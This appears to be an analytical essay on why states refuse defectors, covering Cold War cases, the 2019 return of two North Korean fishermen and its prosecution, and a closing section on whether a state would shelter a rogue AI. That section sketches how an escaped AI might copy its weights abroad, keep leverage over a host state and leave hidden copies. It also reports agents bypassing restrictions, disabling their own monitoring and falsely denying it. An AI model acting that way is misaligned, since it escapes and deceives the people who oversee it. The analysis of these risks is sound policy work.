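The critics' main legal argument was that the men were not foreigners. Article 3 of the constitution defines South Korea's territory as the whole Korean peninsula, and the country's courts have long treated North Koreans as nationals. A state can deny refugee status to a foreigner who has committed murder, but it has no equivalent power to expel its own citizens. The South's law on defectors lets the government deny protection to someone who has committed a serious crime, but "protection" there means help with settling, such as housing and money, and losing it does not make a person deportable.

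On this view, the government should have put the men on trial in the South. It had jurisdiction, since South Korean criminal law covers crimes that nationals commit anywhere. The men would have had lawyers and a public hearing, and if convicted they could have faced life in prison.

The critics' other argument rested on the UN Convention against Torture, which South Korea joined in 1995 and which protects even murderers, of any nationality, from return to torture. Rights groups think the two men probably faced torture or execution, according to NK News' *South Korean officials avoid jail for forced repatriation of DPRK fishermen* (2025). North Korea has not said what it did with them. The critics' argument seems decisive, because officials could hardly have doubted how the North would treat two confessed killers who had tried to defect.

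### The letter to Kim Jong Un

On 21 November 2019 North Korea's state news agency disclosed that Moon had written to the North Korean leader, Kim Jong Un, on 5 November, inviting him to a summit with Southeast Asian leaders in Busan later that month. The South had offered to return the two fishermen on the day of the letter, and critics concluded that Moon had sent them home to please Kim.

Moon wanted to please Kim. As The New York Sun recounts, Moon still hoped for reconciliation, but Kim had shown little interest in him since Kim's summit with President Trump failed in Hanoi that February. North Korea doesn't seem to have demanded the men. Chung Eui-yong, Moon's national security adviser, said in 2022 that the North had not asked for them and that the South had approached it first because it had to check that the North would accept them. The Coast Guard had similarly prompted the Soviets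 to ask for Kudirka. Chung offered his account as proof that the North had applied no pressure, but it is also consistent with the South being keen to do the North a favour.

The matching dates are weaker evidence than they look. Moon's office said that the letter was a reply to Kim's condolences on the death of Moon's mother on 29 October, which would explain why it went out in early November. Officials had also decided to return the men the day before the letter went out. And in June 2019, when Moon was courting the North just as hard, his government let two of the four North Koreans who had sailed into the port of Samcheok stay in the South, though neither of those two had been accused of murder.

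The killings therefore explain the refusal better than the summit does, but relations with the North may explain why the government acted so quickly. A long investigation and a murder trial in Seoul would have kept the case in the news for months, and the North would probably have resented it. Acting quickly also helped the government at home, because it left no time for a lawyer or a judge to intervene. Nobody has produced a document showing that the invitation influenced the decision, but the public record is limited because the court heard much of the later trial in private.

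### From photographs to an indictment

Moon's party lost the presidency to Yoon Suk Yeol, a conservative, who took office in May 2022. Within two months, his government had reopened the case. The National Intelligence Service (NIS), the South's spy agency, filed a criminal complaint against its own former director, Suh Hoon, accusing him of cutting the fishermen's questioning short. The unification ministry reversed its position and said the return had been wrong.

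On 12 July 2022 the ministry published photographs of the handover, and a few days later a video. In some of the photographs, one of the men struggles as officials drag him towards the line where North Korean soldiers are waiting. The pictures made it very hard to believe that the men had not wanted to stay, though they were little help in judging whether the return was legal.

Prosecutors indicted four of Moon's former officials on 28 February 2023. The main charge was abuse of power, as NK News' *Former ROK cabinet officials indicted over forced repatriation of North Koreans* reported. In South Korean law, an official commits this crime by misusing authority to make someone do what they have no duty to do, or to stop someone from exercising a right. Prosecutors said the four had made subordinates carry out an unlawful return and deprived the fishermen of their right to stay in the South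 and stand trial there. The charges also included preparing false public documents. All four denied wrongdoing.

### Two rulings

On 19 February 2025 the Seoul Central District Court found all four guilty of sending the men back despite their pleas to stay (The Korea Times, 2025). Prosecutors had asked for three to five years in prison, but the court deferred the sentences. A deferred case in effect becomes void after two years (The Asia Business Daily, 2025). On 21 October 2026 the Seoul High Court replaced three of the deferrals with suspended prison terms. A suspended term also keeps a person out of prison if they stay out of trouble, but the court has imposed a sentence, which it does not do in a deferral.

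| Official | Post in 2019 | District court, February 2025 | High court, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chung Eui-yong | National security adviser | 10 months, deferred | 18 months, suspended for three years |
| Suh Hoon | Director of the NIS | 10 months, deferred | 18 months, suspended for three years |
| Kim Yeon-chul | Unification minister | 6 months, deferred | One year, suspended for two years |
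| Noh Young-min | Presidential chief of staff | 6 months, deferred | Acquitted |

Both courts held that the return was illegal, but they differed mainly over how far to excuse the officials. The district court gave weight to the brutality of the killings and to what it called an institutional gap, meaning that the division of Korea had left no proper procedure for such a case. It thought the officials had "failed to make rational judgments in an exceptional situation", as translated in The Asia Business Daily's *Moon Administration's 'Forced Repatriation of North Korean Fishermen'*.

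South Korean law did leave a gap, since the South could not simply extradite someone to a state it did not recognise. That difficulty might help excuse a wrong decision, but it is a weaker excuse for deciding in only two days. The men were in custody, and nothing in the published accounts suggests that waiting would have put anyone at risk.

The High Court focused on the government's haste. It noted that the government had decided on the return within two days and carried it out within five, despite an official's warning that it had no legal basis and needed careful review. Captain Brown's staff at the Coast Guard's Boston headquarters in 1970 had also wanted guidance from above before returning Kudirka. The South Korean judges treated the fishermen as South Korean nationals whose basic rights the return had violated. They added that the return had made even North Koreans already settled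 in the South afraid of being sent back.

That fear had some basis. More than 30,000 North Koreans lived in the South, and their right to stay rested on the same South Korean nationality that the government had ignored when it returned the fishermen. Most of them had no reason to expect a murder accusation, but they had now seen the government act on one without a trial.

The High Court acquitted Noh because it could not conclude that he had conspired in the abuse of power or taken part in the decision. It also acquitted the other three of preparing false documents. Chung, Suh and Kim appealed to the Supreme Court on 27 October, according to The Korea Herald's *3 ex-officials appeal to top court over 2019 deportation of N. Koreans* (2026). The next day prosecutors said they would appeal Noh's acquittal but not the acquittals over documents, which they thought they had little chance of overturning,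 according to The Korea Times' *Prosecution not to appeal partial acquittal of ex-officials in 2019 deportation* (2026). Prosecutors argued that the High Court had misread the law on joint perpetrators, Seoul Shinmun (2026) reported. The Supreme Court had not ruled by early December 2026.

### "Must we accept them unconditionally?"

The High Court's ruling angered Moon's party, which was back in power. Im Jong-seok, another of Moon's former chiefs of staff, asked whether the South now had to accept anyone who fled the North, however terrible their crimes there, because they counted as South Korean nationals. Lee (2026), writing for the Korean news site Insight, also reports a quarrel in parliament the same day. Seo Young-kyo, who chaired the judiciary committee, defended the return, and when an opposition member objected, she told him to take in all the killers himself.

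South Korea could have accepted the men and tried them for murder rather than setting them free, which partly answers Im. His argument is stronger when the evidence is too weak for a conviction. South Korea would then have to let someone it believed to be a killer live there freely, as any country does when a citizen is acquitted of murder.

Jung (2026), in *Spy chief upholds Seoul's controversial repatriation of North Korean fishermen*, reports that the current director of the NIS, Lee Jong-seok, also thinks the South was right to return the two men. He gave this as his personal view at a closed parliamentary hearing on 29 October, eight days after the High Court sentenced his predecessor Suh. The convictions have evidently not persuaded Lee, who might face the same decision, that the return was wrong.

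### The risk to officials

The Coast Guard officers who returned Kudirka were reprimanded, and two of them retired early. In the fishermen's case, prosecutors charged much more senior officials, a national security adviser, a spy chief and a minister, and the case ended in criminal convictions. These were the first charges of their kind in South Korea. None of the officials has gone to prison for the return, but they have spent more than three years as defendants, which might well discourage later officials from doing the same.

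The risk depended partly on politics. Prosecutors brought the charges only after the opposing party had won the presidency and opened the files, and critics called the case politically motivated. Politics may explain why the case started, but it continued after the officials' own party was back in power. The High Court imposed heavier sentences, and prosecutors then appealed the one full acquittal.

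The case also depended on the men's nationality. The High Court could say that the officials had violated the rights of South Koreans, which made the return something like exiling a citizen without trial. Officials who turn away a foreigner would rarely face so clear a charge, even if they broke a treaty. The two fishermen had no well-known supporters of their own, but a later government wanted to take up their case, which is unusual.

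A more ordinary case followed a month after the ruling. On 3 November 2026 South Koreans found a North Korean fishing boat adrift in international waters with seven men aboard. The Korea Times' *N. Korean fishing boat repatriated, with 1 crewman opting to stay* (2026) reports that six went home on 27 November and that the seventh will receive protection as a defector. *S. Korea repatriates 6 rescued North Korean fishing crew* (Jung, 2026) notes that the return came 24 days after the rescue, compared with five days in 2019. Officials may have become more careful, or the return may have taken longer to arrange because the North had stopped answering the South's regular hotlines in 2023. The cases also differ in that nobody had accused these seven men of a crime.

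## The reasons for refusal compared

The two fishermen had confessed to killing sixteen people, while Simas Kudirka had done nothing worse than jump onto an American ship, yet officials sent all three back. Seven refusals compare like this:

| | Kudirka, 1970 | Tolkachev, 1977–78 | Medvid, 1985 | Mitrokhin, 1992 | Wang, 2012 | Snowden, 2013 | Fishermen, 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value to the host | Low | Very high, but unclear at first | Low | Very high | Disputed | Low for most states | Low |
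| Doubt about bona fides | Slight | Strong | None | Probable | Some doubt about his story | None | Some doubt that they wanted to defect |
| Could the host keep him or get him out? | Yes | Not needed, as he stayed in Moscow | Yes | Yes | Could keep him for a while, but probably not get him out | Yes, if he could reach it | Yes |
| What the origin state could do | Protest, end fishing talks | Expel CIA officers | Protest, sour a summit | Little | Besiege the consulate, cancel a visit | Cut trade benefits | Rebuff peace efforts |
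| Record | Unproven theft claim | Nothing known | Nothing known | Retired KGB archivist | Brutality, corruption | Espionage charges | Confessed killings |
| Who decided | Coast Guard captain, following an admiral on sick leave | CIA headquarters | Two Border Patrol agents | Unknown | Probably the State Department | Ministers and presidents | Security adviser, spy chief and a minister |
| How fast | Under an hour | 13 months of refusals | The same night | Unknown | 33 hours | Two days to several weeks | Two days |
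| Outcome | Returned, later freed | Accepted in the end | Returned | Britain took him | Questioned, then left with Beijing officials | Asylum in Russia | Returned, fate unknown |

Being useful did little to protect would-be defectors from refusal. Tolkachev and Mitrokhin were far more useful than the sailors and still met with refusals. Keeping the person usually wasn't the problem either, since the host could have held Kudirka, Medvid, Mitrokhin or the fishermen with little trouble.

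### A rule for the host

A government that thought only of its own interests would shelter a defector when

pV > K + R + D

Here p is the chance that the person is genuine, and V is their value to the host if they are. K is the cost of custody, including getting the person out of a hostile country. R is the expected harm from the origin state's retaliation, and D is the damage that sheltering the person would do to the host's reputation. D is negative when refusing would damage that reputation more than sheltering would.

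The rule leaves out the harm a false defector can do, which mattered a great deal in Tolkachev's case but hardly at all in Wang's, since nobody seems to have thought Beijing had sent him. It also leaves out the law, and the defector's life counts only through its effect on the host's reputation.

V should include only what shelter would add. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Wang's knowledge, documents and recordings were worth 60 points to the United States, and that he had given away half of that value before officials had to decide. Sheltering him would then add at most 30 points. With a p of 0.8, the expected gain is at most 24 points. If K is 15, R is 20 and D is 5, the downsides total 40 points, so the United States should refuse him.

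| Input | Assumed | Change that would reverse the decision by itself |
|---|---|---|
| p | 0.8 | None; certainty would raise the gain only to 30 |
| V | 30 | Above 50 |
| K | 15 | None; free custody would still leave costs of 25 |
| R | 20 | Below 4 |
| D | 5 | Below −11 |

On these numbers, it made no difference that Wang was right about the murder. Even if officials had been certain he was truthful, they already had the accusation and did not need to shelter him to get it. If he had said nothing until they promised to protect him, all 60 points would have depended on sheltering him, and the expected gain of 48 would have exceeded the costs. Halving both K and R would also have been enough, because it would have cut the costs to 22.5.

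Wang's American defenders mostly disagree with the administration about V and R. Kenneth deGraffenreid, who called Wang "pure gold", put V far above 50. John Tkacik, the former State Department China specialist, disputed the administration's estimate of R, telling the Washington Free Beacon that the meeting with Xi Jinping was "a waste of effort" in hindsight and that anything Wang revealed over the following weeks would have been a net benefit. Officials did not have that hindsight in February 2012, but they may well have overrated the visit.

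Tkacik also thought the diplomats had hesitated to seek more information from Wang because they saw no way to get him out of China. If he is right, they made a mistake even by the rule, because the harder it was to keep Wang, the more reason they had to question him while he was in the building.

Two months later the same State Department sheltered the blind lawyer Chen Guangcheng, and D had changed more than any other input. Chen had almost no intelligence value. With Wang's figures for K and R, sheltering him would make sense only if D were below −35, meaning that officials thought leaving him outside would be very damaging or simply wrong. Hillary Clinton also found a way to lower R. The BBC reported that she told Chatham House that Chinese officials had asked her not to mention Chen to President Hu Jintao or Premier Wen Jiabao. She agreed, and those meetings went ahead as "very formal,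 very predictable" occasions.

### Between shelter and refusal

A host can often get part of V while avoiding most of the drawbacks of taking the person in. It can question them and then let them go, as the Americans did with Wang. According to the Free Beacon, the CIA got information from him that would help it operate in China, where the security services watch foreign officials closely. In 1963, the United States kept photographs of Alexandr Cherepanov's papers, while Cherepanov suffered the consequences.

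Some intermediate outcomes are kinder. A service can ask a volunteer to stay in his job, as the CIA did with Tolkachev once it trusted him. An embassy can give temporary refuge and bargain over the person's departure, as the American embassy in Beijing did for Fang Lizhi. The Free Beacon described a plan in which the Americans would have helped Wang slip out of the consulate and promised him asylum at any other American post in the region he could reach. No American post can grant asylum, so the promise would really have meant refuge and perhaps later admission to the United States. Wang would have had to use his own skills and resources to get out of China, which would have shifted much of K from the United States to him.

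A government can also offer shelter that the person has no way of reaching, as Venezuela did for Edward Snowden.

Of these options, the host usually gives up the least by questioning a defector and sending them back, because it keeps the information. This is close to the worst outcome for the defector, who has used up what they had to bargain with and given the origin state proof of disloyalty. A careful defector therefore holds something back, but withholding their best material makes them look less genuine and less valuable, which lowers both p and V in the eyes of the officials judging them. The host could break the deadlock by promising protection first, but it would then be committing itself before it knew what it was getting.

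### Did officials weigh the costs?

Strategic calculation explains the refusals to take Snowden fairly well. The decisions were made by ministers and presidents, most of whom could read his documents in the newspapers, and they knew that Washington would be angry. Ecuador became less willing to take him as American threats grew. Calculation also fits Wang's case. Solomon and Barrett reported that the American government seems to have decided early on that he was not an intelligence asset, as a KGB defector had once been. They described the two main priorities of the State Department's guidance on walk-ins as protecting American posts and obtaining intelligence, which are close to K and V.

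Calculation poorly explains Kudirka's return. He had little intelligence value, but keeping him would have taken almost no effort, since the cutter was less than two hours from port. If the Soviet ambassador was telling the truth, Moscow would have protested and forgotten the matter within a day. Returning Kudirka caused demonstrations in several cities and a congressional inquiry, so D was strongly negative. The rule therefore favours keeping him even if V is zero.

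Admiral Ellis did consider the talks about flounder, and he may have judged his Coast Guard district's interests correctly. But those interests differed from the interests of the United States as a whole. Even the federal official in charge of the talks thought the cutter should take Kudirka ashore.

Listening to Mitrokhin carried so little risk that, if the Americans gave him no hearing, as some accounts say, their refusal is also hard to explain as calculation. The return of the fishermen looks more calculated. President Moon's government avoided a difficult trial and a quarrel with the North, though it badly misjudged how the decision would look once photographs came out.

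Calculation could be made to explain every case, because anyone who already knows the outcome can choose a value of D that produces it. I could as easily have invented numbers for Wang that favoured shelter.

A better test is whether officials asked about the inputs at the time. They did in Wang's case, but nobody in the calls about Kudirka asked what he knew.

### Was the law the reason?

Legal ineligibility does not seem to explain the refusals, because states turned away even the people with the strongest legal positions. Kudirka was on an American ship in American waters and Medvid was on American soil, yet officials returned both within hours. South Korean courts later ruled that the fishermen's return was illegal.

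Fang and Chen had no better right to asylum inside an embassy than Wang had inside a consulate, but the Americans sheltered them. Jeffrey Bader, who had advised President Obama on China, told Myers and Landler that sheltering Fang, a major human rights figure, during the Tiananmen protests was "a special case" and should not be a precedent for a provincial police commissioner. That distinction is reasonable, but it is political, since the rules on embassy asylum were the same for Fang and Wang.

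American law also allowed exceptions such as parole, which was possible in "politically sensitive" cases, according to the guidance that Solomon and Barrett cite. Wang's case was certainly sensitive. Parole would not have got him past the police outside, but that was a practical obstacle rather than a legal one.

Solomon and Barrett also quote an immigration lawyer, Jim Tom Haynes, who found Wang's hope of asylum "far-fetched" because the case seemed to concern domestic Chinese matters. Haynes said diplomats would not want to encourage such requests because of the diplomatic mess and the flood of people seeking refuge in embassies that could follow.

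The law still mattered. It closed some routes completely, including asylum at an American consulate. It also gave governments a respectable reason for a refusal they wanted anyway, as with Snowden in Europe. A legal reason makes refusal less embarrassing and therefore more attractive.

### Were the refusals mistakes?

The best explanation for the refusals of Kudirka and Medvid is error by officials who lacked authority or information. The Coast Guard had good advice in Boston. Mann records that the district's legal officer, Jerome Flanagan, told Captain Brown at the afternoon conference that if the man got aboard, the cutter should keep him and bring him to Boston. At about 6 p.m. Brown told his duty officer that it might be best to take Kudirka to New Bedford. He then consulted Ellis again and dropped the idea.

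The U.S. Coast Guard's own short history, *USCGC Vigilant*, is kinder to its officers. It says Ellis ordered the return after ten hours had passed and attempts to get guidance from the State Department had failed. Mann's timings contradict this. Ellis gave his opinion at 1:20 p.m., almost two hours before the State Department asked the Coast Guard to notify it once the man was aboard. His last call that day was at 7:30 p.m., less than seven hours after the cutter's first warning.

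One way to recognise this kind of error is by how senior officials reacted when they found out. They surrounded a Soviet ship to get Medvid back, and they rewrote the rules after Kudirka's return. But Clinton defended the handling of Wang in public and again in her memoir, and South Korea's current spy chief still thinks the fishermen's return was right. Those decisions may have been wrong, but they were deliberate. The South Korean officials had the authority to investigate further, and one of their staff had warned them that the return had no legal basis.

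Tolkachev's case falls in between. CIA headquarters had full authority to answer him but knew little about him, partly because it would not let its officers ask. It later reversed its decision. Too little is known about who refused Mitrokhin to say whether the refusal was a mistake or a judgment.

Error therefore best explains the refusals by junior officials, while calculation better explains those by senior ones. This may be because a minister usually thinks about how the decision will look in the newspapers, while a junior officer has the origin state's representatives in front of him and may never consider it. But only two of the seven decisions clearly came from the lower ranks, so the pattern could be a coincidence.

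### Refugees from a rival

Political scientists have used far more cases to study whether states prefer refugees from their enemies, and the theory resembles the rule for defectors. In *Safe Haven*, Salehyan (2001) argued that taking an enemy's refugees discredits its government, reduces its population and helps an opposition form in exile. Taking a friend's refugees implies that the friend abuses human rights, which can damage an alliance or trade. Salehyan thought these interests explained American refugee policy much better than humanitarian norms did.

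The statistical evidence is mostly consistent. Moorthy and Brathwaite (2019), in *Refugees and rivals*, analysed refugee flows from 1951 to 2008 and found that countries tended to receive refugees from their rivals and were reluctant to accept them from neighbouring allies. Abdelaaty (2021), in *Rivalry, ethnicity, and asylum admissions worldwide*, found a similar preference for refugees from adversaries and found that policymakers also favoured groups who shared their ethnic identity.

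Jackson and Atkinson (2019), in *The Refugee of my Enemy is my Friend*, asked which kind of rivalry matters. They distinguished ideological rivals, who dispute whose system is better, from rivals over territory or international influence. They studied pairs of states from 1960 to 2006 and counted each direction separately, so Cubans going to the United States and Americans going to Cuba were different observations. Their main models used 437,607 yearly observations and UN figures on accepted refugees.

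In a given year, the chance that one state accepted any refugees from another was 6.4 percent for an average pair of states and 35.2 percent for ideological rivals. These figures do not adjust for other differences between pairs, such as whether the two states share a border, so Jackson and Atkinson also fitted a two-part model. The first part used war and repression in the sending state to estimate whether there were likely to be any refugees to accept. The second estimated how many the receiving state took, adjusting for factors including borders, wealth, population, democracy and shared ethnic groups.

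In that model, ideological rivalry had a coefficient of 5.221. Because the model uses the logarithm of the expected number of refugees, this corresponds to about 185 times as many expected refugees, other things being equal. The 95 percent range is wide, roughly 39 to 890 times, but even the low end is a large effect. A shared border had a similar coefficient, 5.155. Rivalry over territory or influence had no statistically clear effect.

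Many ideological rivals also competed over something else, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over global influence. Adding up the model's coefficients for such a pair gives a multiplier of only about 26, although two of the three coefficients are statistically uncertain. The main result held when Jackson and Atkinson left out the United States, all the major powers or all neighbouring states. But it is based on only 39 ideologically opposed pairs, 23 of which had any admissions, and on about 1 percent of the refugees in the data.

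American policy in Latin America illustrates this. Jackson and Atkinson write that between 1988 and 2002, the United States granted refugee status to as many as 99 percent of Cuban asylum seekers in some years. For Guatemalans and Salvadorans, the share was often below 10 percent and sometimes below 1 percent, even though large numbers of people were fleeing all three countries.

Jackson and Atkinson's explanation is that a state which calls its rival oppressive would undermine its own argument by turning away the rival's victims. This is D again, and it helps explain why Americans were so angry about Kudirka. It also fits the offers to Snowden, which came from Washington's ideological opponents. The returns of Kudirka and Medvid went against the general pattern, which is some further evidence that they were mistakes. When the fishermen were returned, Moon was trying to reconcile with the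 North, so he had less to gain from showing that North Koreans preferred the South.

These studies are still weak evidence about any single defector. The states that accepted refugees took just under 4,000 a year on average from a given country, and a government can admit thousands of people while returning one sailor. The risk of retaliation may also differ. Salehyan, in *The Externalities of Civil Strife*, argued that refugee flows can make military disputes between the sending and receiving states more likely, but he was writing about mass flight from civil wars. A lone defector is unlikely to start a military dispute, though someone like Wang can cause a diplomatic crisis where a thousand farmers would not.

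### How both blocs restricted defection

The historian Erik Scott's book *Defectors* (2023) describes how the United States encouraged displaced Soviet citizens in Germany to seek asylum after the Second World War, but admitted only selected people, mostly with military or scientific backgrounds. Scott spent ten years researching in twenty archives and drew heavily on declassified KGB and CIA files, according to the University of Kansas' *Book exposes complex motivations of defectors during Cold War* (2023). Publishers Weekly's review, *Defectors* (2023), quotes his phrase "inter-imperial collusion" for the way the two superpowers regulated defection despite their rivalry.

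In Scott's account, competition for defectors led to this cooperation. The Harriman Institute's *Book Talk. “Defectors”* (2023) summarises the argument that both powers wanted to control the places defectors moved through, such as embassies, the seas and the air. They had some reason to, since no government wants hijacking to become a normal way of emigrating, even though Americans celebrated people who hijacked aircraft to escape the Soviet bloc.

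Shared restrictions explain the rules better than they explain individual refusals. They help explain why the United States refused to grant asylum in its embassies even while it praised defectors. But there is no sign that Captain Brown returned Kudirka under any understanding with Moscow, and in Medvid's case the two governments came close to a fight over a ship.

Scott told the University of Kansas that people defected for many reasons, including family problems and alcoholism, but governments presented their flight as a political choice. He thinks this created a lasting idea of refugees as people who make a political choice. That idea worked against people who could not explain themselves in political terms. Medvid wanted "to live in an honest country", and the Border Patrol took him for an ordinary ship-jumper. Wang feared a former boss, and his American critics could say that he was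 no freedom fighter.

### Refusals nobody hears about

None of this shows what share of defectors states refuse, because many cases never become public. Jackson and Atkinson had a similar problem when their data showed no refugees from one country in another, since either nobody had come or the host had refused them. They could use wars and repression to estimate which was more likely. This method doesn't work for individual colonels and engineers, who may defect from a peaceful country for private reasons.

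The refusals in the table became known in unusual ways. Fishermen from New Bedford watched the Soviets take Kudirka. Police surrounded Wang's consulate, WikiLeaks published Snowden's requests, and a photographer took a picture of a message about the two North Koreans. Tolkachev's early rejections are public because he eventually became one of the CIA's best agents, and Mitrokhin's are public because the British accepted him. If both men had given up, the United States would probably still not know how much they had to offer.

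Successful defections can stay secret too, especially when the person remains in place as a spy or takes a new name. The distortion depends on which secrets come out more often. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that 1,000 people approach foreign missions, and the hosts accept 200 and refuse 800. If 10 percent of the acceptances and 1 percent of the refusals become public, historians will know of 20 acceptances and 8 refusals. They will conclude that hosts accept about 71 percent of defectors, rather than 20 percent. If refusals become public more often than acceptances, historians will underestimate the acceptance rate.

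The known refusals are probably also atypical. A blunder that leads to an inquiry produces hundreds of pages of testimony, far more than a sensible decision to send a fraud home, which might be recorded in perhaps one cable. The table may therefore make officials look more careless than they usually are. It may also miss many cases like Wang's, in which the host gets what it can from the would-be defector and the two governments agree to say nothing.

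American files might eventually help, but the most useful ones will be the hardest to get. Under the State Department's 2009 walk-in guidance, once the intelligence agencies take over a case, reports on the person go through their own channels, so the State Department's ordinary records would mainly cover people the agencies did not want.

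## Would a state refuse to shelter a rogue AI?

Suppose an AI system has escaped its developer's control and writes to a foreign government. It offers to break into computer networks, do weapons research or reveal how its developer builds AI. In return, it asks for computers to run on and protection from anyone who would shut it down. The foreign country would be the host state, and the country where the developer operates would be the origin state.

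No case of a state sheltering a rogue AI or turning one away had come to light by early December 2026. Sourbut wrote in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (October 2026) that AI agents had already broken into other people's systems and out of their own test environments, but that a full escape was still hypothetical. Predictions about how a government would respond are therefore inferences from a few human cases, and some of these inferences are weak because an AI is not a person.

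### What shelter would mean

An AI system consists mainly of its model weights, the file of numbers that training produces. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computers can run the system. A host state therefore has choices that it would not have with a human defector.

| Host's response | What the AI gets | What the host gets | Nearest human case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give it computers and let it act | Shelter | Its work and its secrets | A defector who settles and works for the host |
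| Run it on isolated machines and question it | Survival as a prisoner | Its secrets and a chance to study it | Yuri Nosenko, whom the CIA kept isolated for over three years |
| Turn it away but store its weights | Nothing, unless the host runs it later | The option of using it | Alexandr Cherepanov, whose papers the CIA photographed before the embassy gave them back |
| Warn the origin state and delete any copy | Nothing | Some goodwill | Simas Kudirka, whom the Coast Guard handed back |

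A host would grant the AI's request only if it let the AI act freely. But the origin state would object even if the host only stored the weights, because the host could run them at any time.

A cautious AI might keep the host from copying it by leaving its weights on machines it had rented elsewhere and sending only samples of its work. But to run on the host's computers, it would have to put a copy there, which the host could then question thousands of times or retrain to be more obedient. Wang Lijun held back his documents as leverage, but an AI that moved into a government's data centre would have little left to bargain with.

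An intelligence service might also tell the AI to stay where it was, just as the CIA was glad to keep Adolf Tolkachev at his institute. An AI that still had access to its developer's network could pass on each new model and method. If the AI had asked to leave, telling it to stay would amount to a refusal, however much the service wanted its help.

### What researchers have written

Researchers seem to have paid little attention to an AI that seeks a state's protection. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) briefly suggests that rogue AIs could make their allies much stronger in return for protection and resources. The AIs could also hide backdoors, which would give them secret access, in the technology they developed for those allies. The overview cites the precedent of Ken Thompson, a programmer who gave himself such access to computers running the Unix operating system.

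In other scenarios, the state acts first. *AI Emergency Preparedness* (2024), a study of the US government's readiness for AI threats, describes an American developer that wants to pause because its safeguards for a powerful model are not yet good enough. A foreign power steals the weights, probably with an insider's help, and uses the model to build stronger ones, which it may then fail to control. A state that accepted an AI's own offer would face much the same risk of losing control.

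A rogue AI might not need a government to shelter it. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, suggest that one could copy itself to scattered data centres and fund this by theft, as North Korea funds some of its projects. In a hypothetical case from *Signals in the Noise* (2026), an AI inside a major laboratory uses stolen credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud computers. Several copies are already running when researchers try to isolate it, and it pays for more computing with rewards for finding software flaws.

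An AI that could do this would be much less desperate than Kudirka. A state could still offer it many advanced chips, reliable power and police who would leave the machines alone.

### How AI agents have behaved so far

In 2026 AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute reported many cases of agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, doing things that nobody had authorised. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the institute had found agents running on Anthropic's Mythos model creating fake profiles, attacking service providers and then wiping the evidence. *OpenAI Bots Go Rogue Again, This Time On US Government Sites* (Greenbaum, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google had all admitted to AI systems hacking across the web by late September.

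More disclosures followed in October. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described unintended actions by its Claude models on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. OpenAI described two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring, according to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026). One agent then falsely denied doing so.

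These incidents are not evidence that AI systems want to defect. In Loughborough University's *AI models ‘escaping’ test lab isn’t evidence of rogue AI*, a cyber security expert blamed one escape from a test environment on careless engineers and "a system doing exactly what it was told to do". That may well explain many of the cases, though OpenAI said it had no satisfying explanation for its own two. A prospective host would have reason to worry either way, because an agent that gets round its developer's restrictions just to finish a task could get round the host's too.

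### What Americans wanted in a simulated crisis

RAND, an American research organisation, ran an exercise on a rogue AI four times over two months, starting in spring 2025 (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025, *Infinite Potential*). The 50 participants, 17 of them current or former government officials and the rest analysts, played the president's senior national security advisers. In the scenario, a cyberattack on vehicles, robots and infrastructure had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and nobody knew who was responsible. A week later in the game, the players learned that uncontrolled AI agents had carried out the attack. The agents were spreading through computer systems worldwide, and nobody knew their goals.

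The players' choices depended on whom they blamed. They would have treated a Chinese attack as an act of war, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted to work quickly with China to lock down networks. They could not prepare for both at once. All four groups said that international cooperation, including with China, would be vital, and suggested opening a back channel to Beijing in advance. They also said that the United States had not done the thinking needed to make a plan.

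The exercise is only indirect evidence about hosts, because everyone in it played an American official and no foreign government took the AI in. But while the players looked for ways to attack the AI, they also thought it would be valuable to capture and study versions of it. A state that feared a rogue AI and didn't want to use it might still keep a copy to study.

### If the origin state knows

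Ecuador became less willing to take Edward Snowden after the United States threatened its trade. This suggests that a government is more likely to refuse a rogue AI when the AI's origin state knows of the offer and can punish the host for accepting it.

The origin state could threaten far worse than trade penalties. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that powerful states can deter one another from destabilising AI projects by threatening to sabotage them. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, by analogy with nuclear mutual assured destruction. A state might begin with spying and secret tampering, move on to open cyberattacks and, as a last resort, bomb data centres. In their view, a state should expect sabotage if any rival thinks its project poses an unacceptable risk. Rivals would probably see a rogue AI in a foreign data centre as such a risk, because the host might lose control of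 it or use it to dominate everyone else.

The threat of sabotage works best against projects that other states can see. Running an advanced AI at scale takes big data centres, which satellites can spot, but the weights fit on storage devices that a person could carry. The threat might therefore deter a government from using a rogue AI but not from keeping a copy.

The host could also lie about deleting the AI. Suppose American officials think there is a 60 percent chance that a host has kept a copy, and the host then announces that it has deleted everything. If a host that is hiding a copy is just as likely to announce this as one that has deleted everything, the officials should still put the chance at 60 percent. The Soviets didn't face this problem when the Coast Guard returned Kudirka, because a person can't be copied.

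Even an honest host state could not show that the AI was gone. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, warns that a contained system might leave dormant copies on devices in many places. Finding every machine running a rogue AI could be effectively impossible, according to *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (2025).

This weakens the prediction, because a host can easily refuse in public but gets little credit for actually deleting the AI. If the origin state will punish the host on suspicion anyway, the host might as well keep the copy. Inspectors could reduce the problem by checking what a data centre's chips were running, but they would have much more trouble finding a copy stored offline.

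The prediction also assumes that the origin state finds out. *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) reports that an OpenAI agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data in June 2026, and that the government did not learn of it until September. A developer that lost a model might be just as slow to tell its own government.

An agreement from November 2026 might speed up such warnings a little. Nine governments and nine companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed a declaration recognising the value of sharing timely information on serious "AI control incidents" and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" (Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026)). They did not promise to warn anyone, or to return or delete an escaped system, and neither the United States nor China signed. The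 companies committed to shutdown mechanisms, but only for operations "within their control", which would not cover a copy in a foreign data centre. The French safety group CeSIA complained that the agreement lacked effective enforcement (Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026)).

Better alerts would probably make states refuse more often, because a host could no longer count on secrecy. But if an alert went to many governments, each of them would also learn that a powerful AI was looking for a state to shelter it.

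### If important talks are under way

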